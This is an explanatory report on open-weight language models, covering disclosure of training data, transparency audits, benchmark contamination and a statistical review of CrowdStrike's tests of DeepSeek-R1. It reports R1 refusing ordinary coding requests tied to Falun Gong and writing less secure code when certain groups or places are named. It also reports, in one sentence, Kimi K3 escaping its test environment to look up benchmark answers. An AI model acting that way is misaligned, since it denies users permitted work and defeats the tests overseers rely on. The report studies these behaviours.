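# Open-weight AI models in unusual situations: what is hidden, how deployers can test, and what documentation they need

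## What an open model release contains and what it leaves out

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. The best known are language models, which take in and produce text. They include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's models. Anthropic's Claude is not open-weight, because Anthropic keeps the parameters on servers it controls and sells access to the model.

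The parameters, or weights, are numbers. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and puts those lists through a long series of multiplications and additions that use the weights as fixed values. The result is a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. This process produces all of the model's output, including refusals and factual errors.

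### The parts of a release

Weights are the product of a long process, most of which the developer (the organisation that trained and released the model) does not release. In pretraining, the developer gathers trillions of tokens, much of it text from the web, filters them, and runs code that gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains it on example answers and often adds reinforcement learning, in which a program or another model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

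| Part | What it does | In a typical open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Supplies the text from which the model picks up language and facts | Absent, or a general description |
| Filtering | Decides which text stays in the data | Absent, or an outline |
| Training code | Produces the weights from the data | Usually absent |
| Post-training | Shapes how the model answers, refuses and follows instructions | Methods in outline, data sometimes |
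| Weights | Fix the calculation | Present |
| Chat template | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads | Usually present |
| Serving settings | Set numerical precision, length limits and how the software picks tokens | Recommendations only; whoever runs the model decides |

The analyst firm RedMonk describes the Model Openness Framework, which grades a release on 17 components, and a simpler G7 scheme with five. The split between pretraining and post-training matters in practice because developers often publish the data for only one of them. Blankvoort (2026) notes in *Assessing data transparency* that the data for fine-tuning, the later training that fits a model to a role, is often public while the pretraining data stays proprietary.

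Filtering is the easiest part to overlook. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered out hacking data before it released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. People who download the model know about this only because Moonshot announced it, since the weights carry no label listing what was removed.

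### Open-weight and open-source

An open-source AI model must meet a much stricter standard than an open-weight one, which anyone can download, though many people use the two terms interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, the organisation behind the standard definition of open-source software, has written a separate definition for AI. The terms of release must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the model (including the code that filtered the data), and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

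That last condition does not require releasing the data itself. A developer may hold back records it cannot legally share, such as medical files, if it describes where they came from and how it selected and labelled them. Some critics want all the data released without exception, for reproducibility and security. The Open Source Initiative replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that such a rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models that can be trained on open data alone. That reply is reasonable as a matter of licensing, but the critics have a point when someone needs to explain a strange answer. A good description of a dataset helps an engineer build a similar model, but it doesn't let them search for the document behind the answer.

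Kimi K3.1 Pro is a current open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, offers the model's files, custom code, instructions for running it and Moonshot's own licence. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as an earlier one, Kimi K3, with far more post-training, in the form of reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains". A hospital or an insurer cannot tell from that phrase whether the training included the kind of documents it uses.

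Marin Snowball is an open-source model that the non-profit-funded lab Open Athena released in October 2026. It has 67 billion parameters and was pretrained on ten trillion tokens. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) states that everything needed to reproduce the model is public. The team made more than 100 post-trained versions and recorded the data, code and design decisions for each. Its map of the released version's ancestry shows 14 models joined by 15 steps. Most of the versions along the way got worse on at least some benchmarks (standard tests), even as the line as a whole improved. Every developer that post-trains in stages can expect such losses, but with Snowball an outsider can see which step caused one.

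Models released this openly are currently weaker. Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Such releases are also rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. The sixteen do not cover every open release, since the same report praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a model, Apertus, with its weights, data and training code. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site also promises documented methods and alignment principles. Other releases fall in between. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) gives Nvidia's Nemotron as the prime example, since Nvidia publishes a good amount of the training data but not all of it.

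### Why public weights still make a black box

Anyone can inspect all 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, but a single weight means nothing on its own. The same weight may play a part in calculations about poetry, tax law and Python. The European Open Source AI Index, a research project that grades releases, describes the weights as "the most inscrutable component".

In ordinary software, if a programmer writes a rule that sends every claim above £5,000 to a human, another programmer can find that line and know what will happen to a claim for £5,001 without running anything. A language model has no such line. The Open Source Initiative contrasts large language models with the Linux kernel, which people wrote and which other people can read and reliably rebuild. Large language models develop their behaviour in ways that are "often unpredictable and inexplicable", and even their creators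 struggle to repeat a training run.

Someone who holds the weights can compute the model's output for any single input. What nobody has is a shortcut from the numbers to the outputs for all the inputs that no one has tried. Trying them all is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible messages of just twenty tokens is

$$100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

Nearly all of those are gibberish, but the sensible remainder is still far too large for any test.

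"Black box" also has a narrower meaning, which describes a tester's access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the ability to read and change the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to an answer. A company that downloads a model has white-box access to it, but the model is still a black box in the everyday sense. If the company rents the same model over the internet instead, it usually has only black-box access, even though it could download the weights. White-box access allows better experiments, such as suppressing an activation to see whether the answer changes, but engineers still have to run those experiments to find out what affects the model's answers.

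### Edge cases

An edge case is an input or situation that is rare in use or absent from the developer's tests. For example, guests will rarely ask a hotel's booking assistant which two o'clock the bar closes at on the night the clocks go back, so that question is an edge case. A council office in north Wales may get emails every morning that switch between Welsh and English in mid-sentence. Although these emails are common, they are also edge cases if the developer never tested text like that.

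Rare cases can still recur when volume is high. A company that receives 200,000 letters a year will see a type of letter that occurs once in 10,000 about twenty times. The company can work out that frequency from its own files, but it is harder to find out whether the developer ever tested anything similar, because that depends on what the developer has chosen to publish.

### Developer, host and deployer

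Suppose a home insurer downloads an open-weight model to read claims letters. For each letter, the model extracts the date and cause of the damage and proposes a team to handle it. The insurer runs the model in its own data centre so that customers' letters stay in-house. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter in a US government report on open-weight models, links this advantage to health care and finance. After a bad storm, the number of letters triples, and the insurer sends the overflow to a host, a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it. In both arrangements, the insurer is the deployer, meaning that it puts the model to use and is responsible for the results.

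A woman writes to an insurer about a burst pipe in her late father's house. Her letter includes a copy of a refusal that a different insurer sent him years earlier, and the model files her claim as already refused.

The developer knows what went into training and could check whether the data included letters that quote other letters, but it does not know that this insurer exists. NTIA points out that developers who release weights can no longer control or see what users do, and cannot take the weights back once people have copies. The host knows which serving software it runs, the numerical precision at which it stores the weights, and whether it has altered the chat template. It knows no more about the training than the public does, and it cannot tell a correctly filed claim from a misfiled one.

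An insurer that runs its own copy of an open-weight model to file claims letters has the letters, years of past decisions and a fair idea of what a wrongly refused claim costs. It can also read every weight in its copy, though this may not help much. It does not know whether the training data contained any claims letters, what the developer filtered out, or whether a hosting company's copy would have filed the same letter the same way. To explain one bad filing, the insurer may need facts from both the developer and the host, and the developer may not know that the insurer uses its model. What each company must legally disclose depends on where it operates.

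The mistake could also spread beyond one insurer. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* says that when a developer withholds data and code, its decisions "become the defaults downstream". The article also cites Hugging Face data showing that about 200 models, or about 0.01% of those on the site, account for nearly half of all downloads. An undisclosed choice in one popular model can therefore end up in many products.

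### Use and standing in late 2026

Open-weight models now do a large share of the world's routine AI work, though the size of that share depends heavily on where it is measured. The most striking figures come from Vercel, whose gateway passes developers' requests to many different models. Open-weight models' share of tokens there rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026), and by October heise online (2026) was reporting more than 70%. These figures cover only one company's traffic, and counting tokens favors cheap models. In August, open-weight models accounted for only 14% of estimated spending on the gateway, according to *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026).

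Broader estimates are lower and inconsistent. In July, Mozilla put open models at roughly a third of real-world use, while the Open Source Initiative, drawing on the same Mozilla report, gives 20% of tokens. Mozilla's survey of developers is easier to interpret. It found that 79% use open models, 71% use closed ones, and half use both. Open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, a gap Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than capability.

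Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about 75% of downloads. They acknowledge that downloads are a poor proxy for use, because automated systems fetch small models repeatedly while a large deployment may download its model once. Still, a given deployer is likely to be running a small model, and a comparison between the best open-weight model and the best closed one provides little information about it.

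The best open-weight models are months behind the best publicly available closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368 points. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger.

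Other measures give similar figures. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general capability index, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn survey, gives two to five months. Open models are further behind in some areas than the average suggests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* calculates a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Mozilla lists scores of 89% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro on a test of finding several planted facts in a million tokens of text, which should worry anyone planning to give long case files to an open model.

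All these comparisons rest on benchmarks. In mid-2026 predictions summarised by 4o4-ai, Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote the download study, credits open labs with great skill at keeping pace on well-established benchmarks, but judges closed models "more robust and generally useful" than open ones with similar scores. This is an experienced observer's opinion, not a measurement. If he is right, open models will fall short mainly on inputs unlike the benchmarks, and deployers can't use a lag in months to judge performance on those inputs.

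## What developers disclose about training data, and what the gaps prevent

A deployer can learn little from benchmarks about how a model handles inputs unlike those tested, so it might look at the training data instead. If the insurer knew that a model had trained on thousands of claims letters, including letters that quote other letters, it could expect fewer surprises when the model reads such letters. For most open-weight models, it cannot find this out. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they publish, and an October 2026 audit scores individual releases.

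### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have scored the largest AI companies since 2023 on how open they are about their foundation models, the large models that many products build on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies. A company earns one point for each of 100 pieces of information that it discloses about its flagship model. Of these points, 34 cover how the model was made, including its data, code and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to misuse.

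Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then respond, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they used the reports to disclose previously unpublished information. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not take part, and might have scored higher if they had. But deployers also have only the public documents, so the two companies' low scores are a fair guide to what deployers will find.

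The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) leads with that fall but also mentions that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some of the revised indicators were stricter. For example, a company could earn a point in 2024 with an incomplete description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

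The list of companies changed as well. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, while the nine returning companies averaged about 49. Those nine had dropped by only five or six points on average, because gains at IBM and Writer partly offset steep falls at Meta and Mistral. The returning companies therefore account for about a third of the overall fall, and the stricter questions may explain some of that third. Some companies did disclose less than before. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens) in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

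Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies, five of which had an open-weight flagship model. Of those five, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, AI21 Labs scored 66, DeepSeek scored 32, and Alibaba scored 26. Meta fell from 60 to 31. Anthropic, which releases no weights, scored 46, higher than DeepSeek, Alibaba, and Meta, although it earned at most three of the 34 points for disclosing how it made its model.

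Deployers should look past the total scores, because an organisation chart earns as many points as a breakdown of the languages in the data. Five of the points cover the training data itself: its size, its languages, its subject areas, whether any outsider has access to it, and whether an outsider could reassemble it. IBM earned all five. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba earned one each, for stating the size. AI21 Labs, which had a total score of 66, earned none.

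### An audit of 41 releases

A developer may document the model a deployer uses better or worse than its flagship. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's indicators, all about pretraining, to 41 releases from 17 model families, using only the developers' own documents. A release got credit for an older document only if the developer had stated that it still applied. ChatGPT made a first pass, and both authors then checked every decision, although the second could see the first's records. The sample includes neither IBM's Granite models nor Moonshot's Kimi.

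The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 of the 24 criteria on average, and the 14 open-source releases met 16.07. The highest open-weight score was 10 and the lowest open-source score was 14.

That comparison is partly circular. Islam and Zaman sorted the releases largely by whether outsiders could get the training code and the data (or enough information about it), and two of the 24 criteria cover almost the same thing. All 14 open-source releases met both, and no open-weight release met either. Four more criteria concern data from the developer's own products and data it has licensed. A developer can earn credit on these by stating that it uses no such data, which is easy for a group that has no products. Without those six criteria, the gap shrinks from 10.9 points to about 5.2. The remaining difference is still useful to a deployer. For example, developers explained how they carried out each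 filtering and cleaning step for all 14 open-source releases, but for only six of the 27 open-weight ones.

Newer models do not reliably come with better documentation. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases, each pair from the same model family. The documentation score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed level in seven. In total, releases lost credit on 38 criteria and gained it on 28. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases.

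An unchanged total score can also hide changes in disclosure. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open-source models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), both scored 17. With OLMo 3, Ai2 gained credit for describing its web crawling, the subject mix of its data and its training hardware. It lost credit on the amount of computing power, who supplied it, and which earlier models OLMo 3 came from, so the model's ancestry became harder to trace.

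A lost point means that the documents for the newer model do not meet a criterion that the older ones met. It does not show that the developer took a document down or changed its practices. Meta, for example, gave less detail about the training data for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 1. For Llama 1, it named seven sources and gave the share of each, from 67% for the web archive Common Crawl down to 2% for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 3.1, it gave four broad categories, the largest of which was general knowledge at 50%. Engineers can read Stack Exchange to see what some of Llama 1's training text was like, but "general knowledge" does not identify a source they could read.

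### Questions the gaps leave open

The table gives Islam and Zaman's counts for the criteria that matter most to a deployer.

| Information disclosed | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Open-source releases (of 14) | Question it would help a deployer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the data | 23 | 14 | Very little on its own |
| Languages and their shares | 2 | 0 | Has the model seen much of the language our customers write in? |
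| Subject areas and their shares | 0 | 3 | Has it seen documents like ours? |
| How the developer filtered and cleaned the data | 6 | 14 | Did the developer remove the kind of text we handle? |
| Data from the developer's own users | 2 | 14 | Did the model train on people's private messages? |
| Earlier models it derives from | 8 | 9 | Will it share another model's faults? |
| Overlap with test questions | 0 | 0 | Do the published scores hold for new questions? |

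Only two releases get credit for disclosing languages, Llama 2 and the first Falcon models, both from 2023. Even a developer that met this criterion might not help the council office in north Wales that gets emails in a mixture of Welsh and English, because the criterion covers only languages that make up at least 1% of the data. In a dataset of ten billion documents, Welsh could appear in 99 million and still go unlisted. Language labels can also be wrong. Islam and Zaman cite a 2022 study by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues that found mislabelled languages in multilingual web datasets.

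None of the 24 criteria covers when the text was written, although Islam and Zaman cite experiments in which the age of the data affected performance, and some effects of the data persisted after fine-tuning. Developers often state a cutoff date, but this is only the date of the newest text. If the rules on flood claims changed three months before the cutoff, most of the text about flood claims would still describe the old rules, and the insurer could not tell which version the model had learned better.

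In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered training text from a model's outputs, and some of it contained personal information. An insurer needs to know whether a model might put a stranger's phone number into a letter to a customer. The risk depends partly on how the developer cleaned the data, since removing duplicate documents reduces memorisation of training text. Only ten of the 27 open-weight releases came with a full list of cleaning methods.

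A model's heritage is the set of earlier models whose weights, outputs or feedback were used to make it. A common example is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weaker results on cyber exploits. Heritage would matter to the insurer if it used a second model to check the first model's filing. If both models learned from the same third model, they may make the same mistakes and agree with each other, even if they come from different companies.

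### When the test questions are in the training data

Train-test overlap is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. No company in the index and no release in the audit met the criterion for disclosing it, which requires developers to report the overlap for every capability test they publish. Meta searched Llama 3.1's training data for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in test questions and published results for its main benchmarks, but it got no credit because it left out other tests. So zero out of 41 does not mean that developers publish nothing about overlap.

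The effect on a score is simple to calculate. Let $s$ be the share of test questions that the model saw in training, $a$ its accuracy on new questions and $m$ its accuracy on the questions it has seen. Then

$$\text{published score} = (1-s)\,a + s\,m,$$

and the score is too high by $s(m-a)$.

Suppose 200 of a test's 1,000 questions were in a model's training data. If the model gets 60% of the new questions right and 95% of the ones it has seen, it will answer 480 + 190 = 670 correctly. Its published score will be 67%, seven points above its accuracy on new questions. A better model that scores 64% without having seen any of the questions would rank below it. The distortion is larger on hard tests. If the first model could answer only 20% of new questions, the same overlap would raise its score to 35%.

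A deployer has to work backwards from the published score, usually without knowing $s$. Suppose the score is 80% and the model answers 95% of seen questions correctly.

| Share of questions seen in training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% |
| 10% | 78.3% |
| 30% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 65.0% |

The error rate on new questions could be anywhere from 20% to 35% with the same published score. The insurer's letters are private, so nearly all count as new questions.

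The 95% is an assumption. A model may gain much more from a question that appeared fifty times in its training data with a worked solution than from one that appeared once without the answer. Searches for shared runs of tokens also miss reworded or translated questions, so a developer's own figure is likely to be too low. A model with internet access may be able to find answers that were not in its training data. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment in August 2026 and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

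### Why developers hold the data back

Copyright, competition, privacy and misuse are the main reasons developers give, or plausibly have, for withholding training data. All four are stronger reasons to withhold the data itself than to withhold basic facts about it.

Disclosing training data is legally risky for developers, because a list of sources could give a plaintiff evidence. Wan and colleagues say that copyright lawsuits discourage openness, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. Even so, a deployer would want to know whether the model it builds on is the subject of a legal dispute. Copyright is also no reason to hide how much of the data is in Welsh or how many test questions it contains. Developers that sell in the EU must now publish a summary of their training data anyway.

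Anthropic cited competition as its reason for not disclosing 27 of the index's 100 items. Google said that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help rivals work out its methods. This argument is strongest for filtering, because anyone can download Common Crawl and much of a developer's advantage may lie in knowing which parts to keep. IBM earned all 34 points for how it made its model, which shows that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM puts the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and it sells Granite to businesses partly on trust. A company that spends far more to build the strongest model on the market has more to lose by disclosing its methods.

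Privacy is a good reason not to publish medical records or private messages, but it doesn't justify refusing to say whether the training data contains any. Withholding the data also gives people only limited protection, because users can sometimes extract training text from the model. Removing personal data before training protects people better, and developers should describe how they do it.

Google's concern about misuse is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text on websites in the hope that a developer will train on it. A detailed list of sources would make this easier the next time the developer collects data. But an attacker can already guess the broad sources that most developers use, such as Wikipedia. A developer that removes dangerous material has a better case for keeping the details private, because a full list of what it removed would help anyone who wanted to train the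 model on that material.

One compromise is to let an outside auditor inspect the data. According to Stanford HAI, IBM is the only company in the index that does this. None of the 41 releases in the audit met the criterion for outside access, which requires the developer to name an independent party that can see the data directly.

### What full disclosure buys

When a developer publishes its training data, other people can look for problems the developer missed. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a public dataset of web pages. According to Islam and Zaman, Dodge's team found that the dataset contained test questions and text from unexpected sources, and that its filters had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minority identities. Outsiders could not have found these problems in a private dataset.

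With an open-source model, the council in north Wales could answer its own question about Welsh by running a language detector on a million randomly chosen training documents. If one document in 5,000 is in Welsh, the sample will contain about 200, which a Welsh speaker could read to check the detector. All 14 open-source releases in the audit came with enough information for outsiders to obtain whatever training data is available to them, but none came with a full language breakdown. A small council may not have anyone who can do this, but a university could do it once and publish the answer for every council.

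Open data also lets people search the training text for passages that appear in a model's answer. Ai2 offers a tool called OLMoTrace that does this for its OLMo models. It uses an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow it, much as a dictionary sorts its entries. To look up a phrase, the software starts in the middle of the index, checks whether the phrase comes earlier or later, and repeats this with the half that remains. This takes only about 42 steps, even with four trillion tokens. OLMoTrace uses these lookups to find long stretches of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. It then discards the common ones and shows the user documents that contain the rest.

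Suppose an OLMo model tells a claimant to report water damage within 14 days, but her policy has no such rule. A search of the model's training data might find the same sentence in another insurer's terms. The deployer would then know to check whether the model repeats other rules from that insurer.

The tool would help much less with the burst-pipe claim that a model filed as already refused. The output was a couple of words that appear in a vast number of documents, so a match would reveal nothing. Exact matching also misses text the model has paraphrased or translated. Even a long and distinctive match does not prove that the document caused the answer, because the model might have learned the same thing from many similar pages. Statistical methods can estimate a document's influence, but they are approximate and require a lot of computation for large models. The direct test is to retrain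 the model without the document and compare the two versions, but very few deployers could afford to do this.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can run that kind of comparison, and Moonshot AI ran one on a whole category of data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training grew, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. It traced the improvement to security tasks in the reinforcement learning and security material in the data for mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

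Moonshot then compared the released model, trained with the cuts, to a version trained without them. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run arbitrary code. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%.

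Removing the hacking data doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solves four tasks in five. Without the cuts, the model would have gained 57.2 points over K3, and the removal reduced that gain by only about a sixth. The remaining gain presumably came from general coding practice, or from security material that Moonshot failed to find. A deployer who had read only that Moonshot removed the hacking data could easily have concluded that the model was bad at hacking. Moonshot corrected that impression with two test scores and did not have to publish any training data.

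The scores are less useful to a defender. A bank might want the model to look for flaws in its old software, a use that Moonshot cites as a benefit of open weights. The test measures how often the model produces a working attack, so the bank cannot tell whether the trimmed model also overlooks more flaws. It cannot compare the two versions because only the trimmed one is public, and it cannot rebuild the other because Moonshot published K3's weights and code but not its training datasets, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. The bank would have to plant known flaws in its own code and count how many the model finds.

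## How hidden training choices show up on unusual inputs

Moonshot was already running hacking tests, so it noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro was learning to attack software. Training can also change how a model handles inputs that nobody tests, and neither the developer nor the deployer is likely to notice those changes.

### How a model comes to rely on the wrong feature

The burst-pipe letter contained another insurer's refusal, and the model filed the new claim as already refused. Training could easily produce that mistake. Suppose the developer's examples include thousands of letters from people whose claims the insurer has refused. Nearly all of them quote the refusal, in words such as "we are unable to accept your claim". Letters about open claims never contain such a sentence.

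Reduce the model to a single score:

$$s = w_A x_A + w_B x_B$$

Here $x_A$ is 1 if the insurer has refused this claim and 0 if it hasn't, and $x_B$ is 1 if the letter contains refusal wording and 0 if it doesn't. The model files a letter as refused when $s$ is above 1. If $x_A$ and $x_B$ are equal in every training example, $s$ depends only on $w_A + w_B$ in those examples, so they don't determine how to divide that sum between the weights. Standard training changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so two weights that start equal stay equal.

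Suppose training stops with both weights at 2. A letter about a refused claim scores 4, a letter about an open claim scores 0, and the model files both correctly. The burst-pipe letter has the wording but not the refusal, so it scores 2 and the model files it as refused.

A developer who sets aside some of the letters for testing will not catch this, because the two features occur together in those letters too. Real models have billions of weights and features that nobody can list, but their training data leaves the same kind of ambiguity.

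A trigger is a word or other feature of the input that changes how the model behaves even though it is irrelevant to the task, unlike refusal wording, which is at least relevant to an insurance claim. Coding tests can easily miss triggers because test writers vary the programming problem but rarely the customer. A function that checks passwords should be equally secure whether the customer is a bank in Ohio or Tibet.

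### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known claim about triggers in an open-weight model comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, an American computer security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released in January 2025. The researchers ran the weights directly, so the filters on DeepSeek's app and website could not affect the results.

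The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Each task came with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. The basic version was "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and the researchers added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They used 121 versions, including the basic one, and sent every combination of task and version five times, for a total of 30,250 responses per model.

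A second language model scored the security of each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a CrowdStrike employee scored 85 randomly chosen responses. The judge's accuracy at identifying vulnerable code was 91%.

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt placed the customer's industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, but gives no rates for either.

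R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in these cases the reasoning often contained a detailed plan and pieces of code, but the answer was a one-sentence refusal. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal came from the weights alone.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike put many triggers into a request for a web app about Uyghurs. R1 built a working sign-up page and an administrator's panel, but the app never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times, though it doesn't say how many, and found severe flaws every time. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

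### How strong the evidence is

If each published rate comes from one version of the prompt, it rests on 50 × 5 = 250 responses. The standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.0375,$$

or 3.75 percentage points. The observed gap of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors. If the Tibet phrase had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear in about 3% of such comparisons. Researchers commonly accept anything below 5%, so this would pass as a single comparison planned in advance.

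CrowdStrike had 120 altered prompts to compare with the basic one. At a 5% threshold, 120 comparisons should produce about six false alarms even if none of the phrases matters. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons:

$$0.05 / 120 \approx 0.0004.$$

The threshold is now a gap of about 3.5 standard errors, and the Tibet result falls well short of it. A single version of the prompt would have needed a vulnerability rate of about 33% to reach it.

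Holm's method is a little more lenient. It compares the strongest result with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The Tibet result would pass only if all 119 others passed first. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) applied Holm's correction to 21,708 trials and repeated the scoring with two judges, so such checks are practical at this scale.

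If all 121 versions had the same true rate of 21%, the highest measured rate would typically be between 27% and 28% by luck alone, and a measured 19% for the basic prompt would not be unusual.

CrowdStrike may have stronger evidence than it published. It lists 25 contexts and nine geopolitical references (counting "none" in each list), which would make 225 combinations, but it tested 121. That total fits if the 13 named organisations appeared without a geopolitical reference and the other 12 contexts were each paired with all nine references, since 13 + 12 × 9 = 121. Tibet would then appear in 12 versions of the prompt, with 3,000 responses in total. Comparing these with the 3,000 responses from the same contexts without a geopolitical reference would cut the standard error to about one point. A rise of three points would then still be statistically significant after correcting for comparisons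 across the eight references.

CrowdStrike's general statement about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong could rest on pooling of this kind, but the company doesn't mention pooling, a statistical test or a correction. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most egregious results, and notes that it gives no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet outside industrial control systems. The suspicion is fair, but it doesn't rule out a pooled effect.

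The figure of 2.2 standard errors is approximate. Five responses to the same task tend to be similar, and both prompts used the same 50 tasks, so an exact test needs the results for each task. Random scoring errors by the judge would make a real gap look smaller, but a judge that penalized code for mentioning Tibet would create a gap where none existed. CrowdStrike does not explain whether it hid such references from the judge or how it counted refusals.

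The evidence for the refusals is much stronger. Even if the 45% figure comes from only 250 responses, its standard error is about three percentage points, and Western models refused almost none of the same requests. A gap that large would remain statistically significant after any correction for multiple comparisons.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The researcher gersonkroiz, on the AI safety training programme MATS, tried to reproduce the code finding and could not (*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*). Some of the prompts were much heavier than CrowdStrike's, such as one about a water-treatment company that promotes Falun Gong. In a separate test with a scanner for known code flaws, gersonkroiz saw no noticeable difference between two triggers and a control.

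This failure is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. In the experiment that copied CrowdStrike's scoring scale, R1 produced vulnerable code about 85% of the time with no trigger. That rate could rise by at most 15 points, so a 43% relative increase was impossible. gersonkroiz also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the MATS team lacked a security background. The gap between the two baselines, 19% and 85%, shows how much these rates depend on the tasks and the judge.

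Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) tested newer models with a different trigger, a statement that the code was for a US federal agency. Vulnerability scores rose above baseline by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. The score did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

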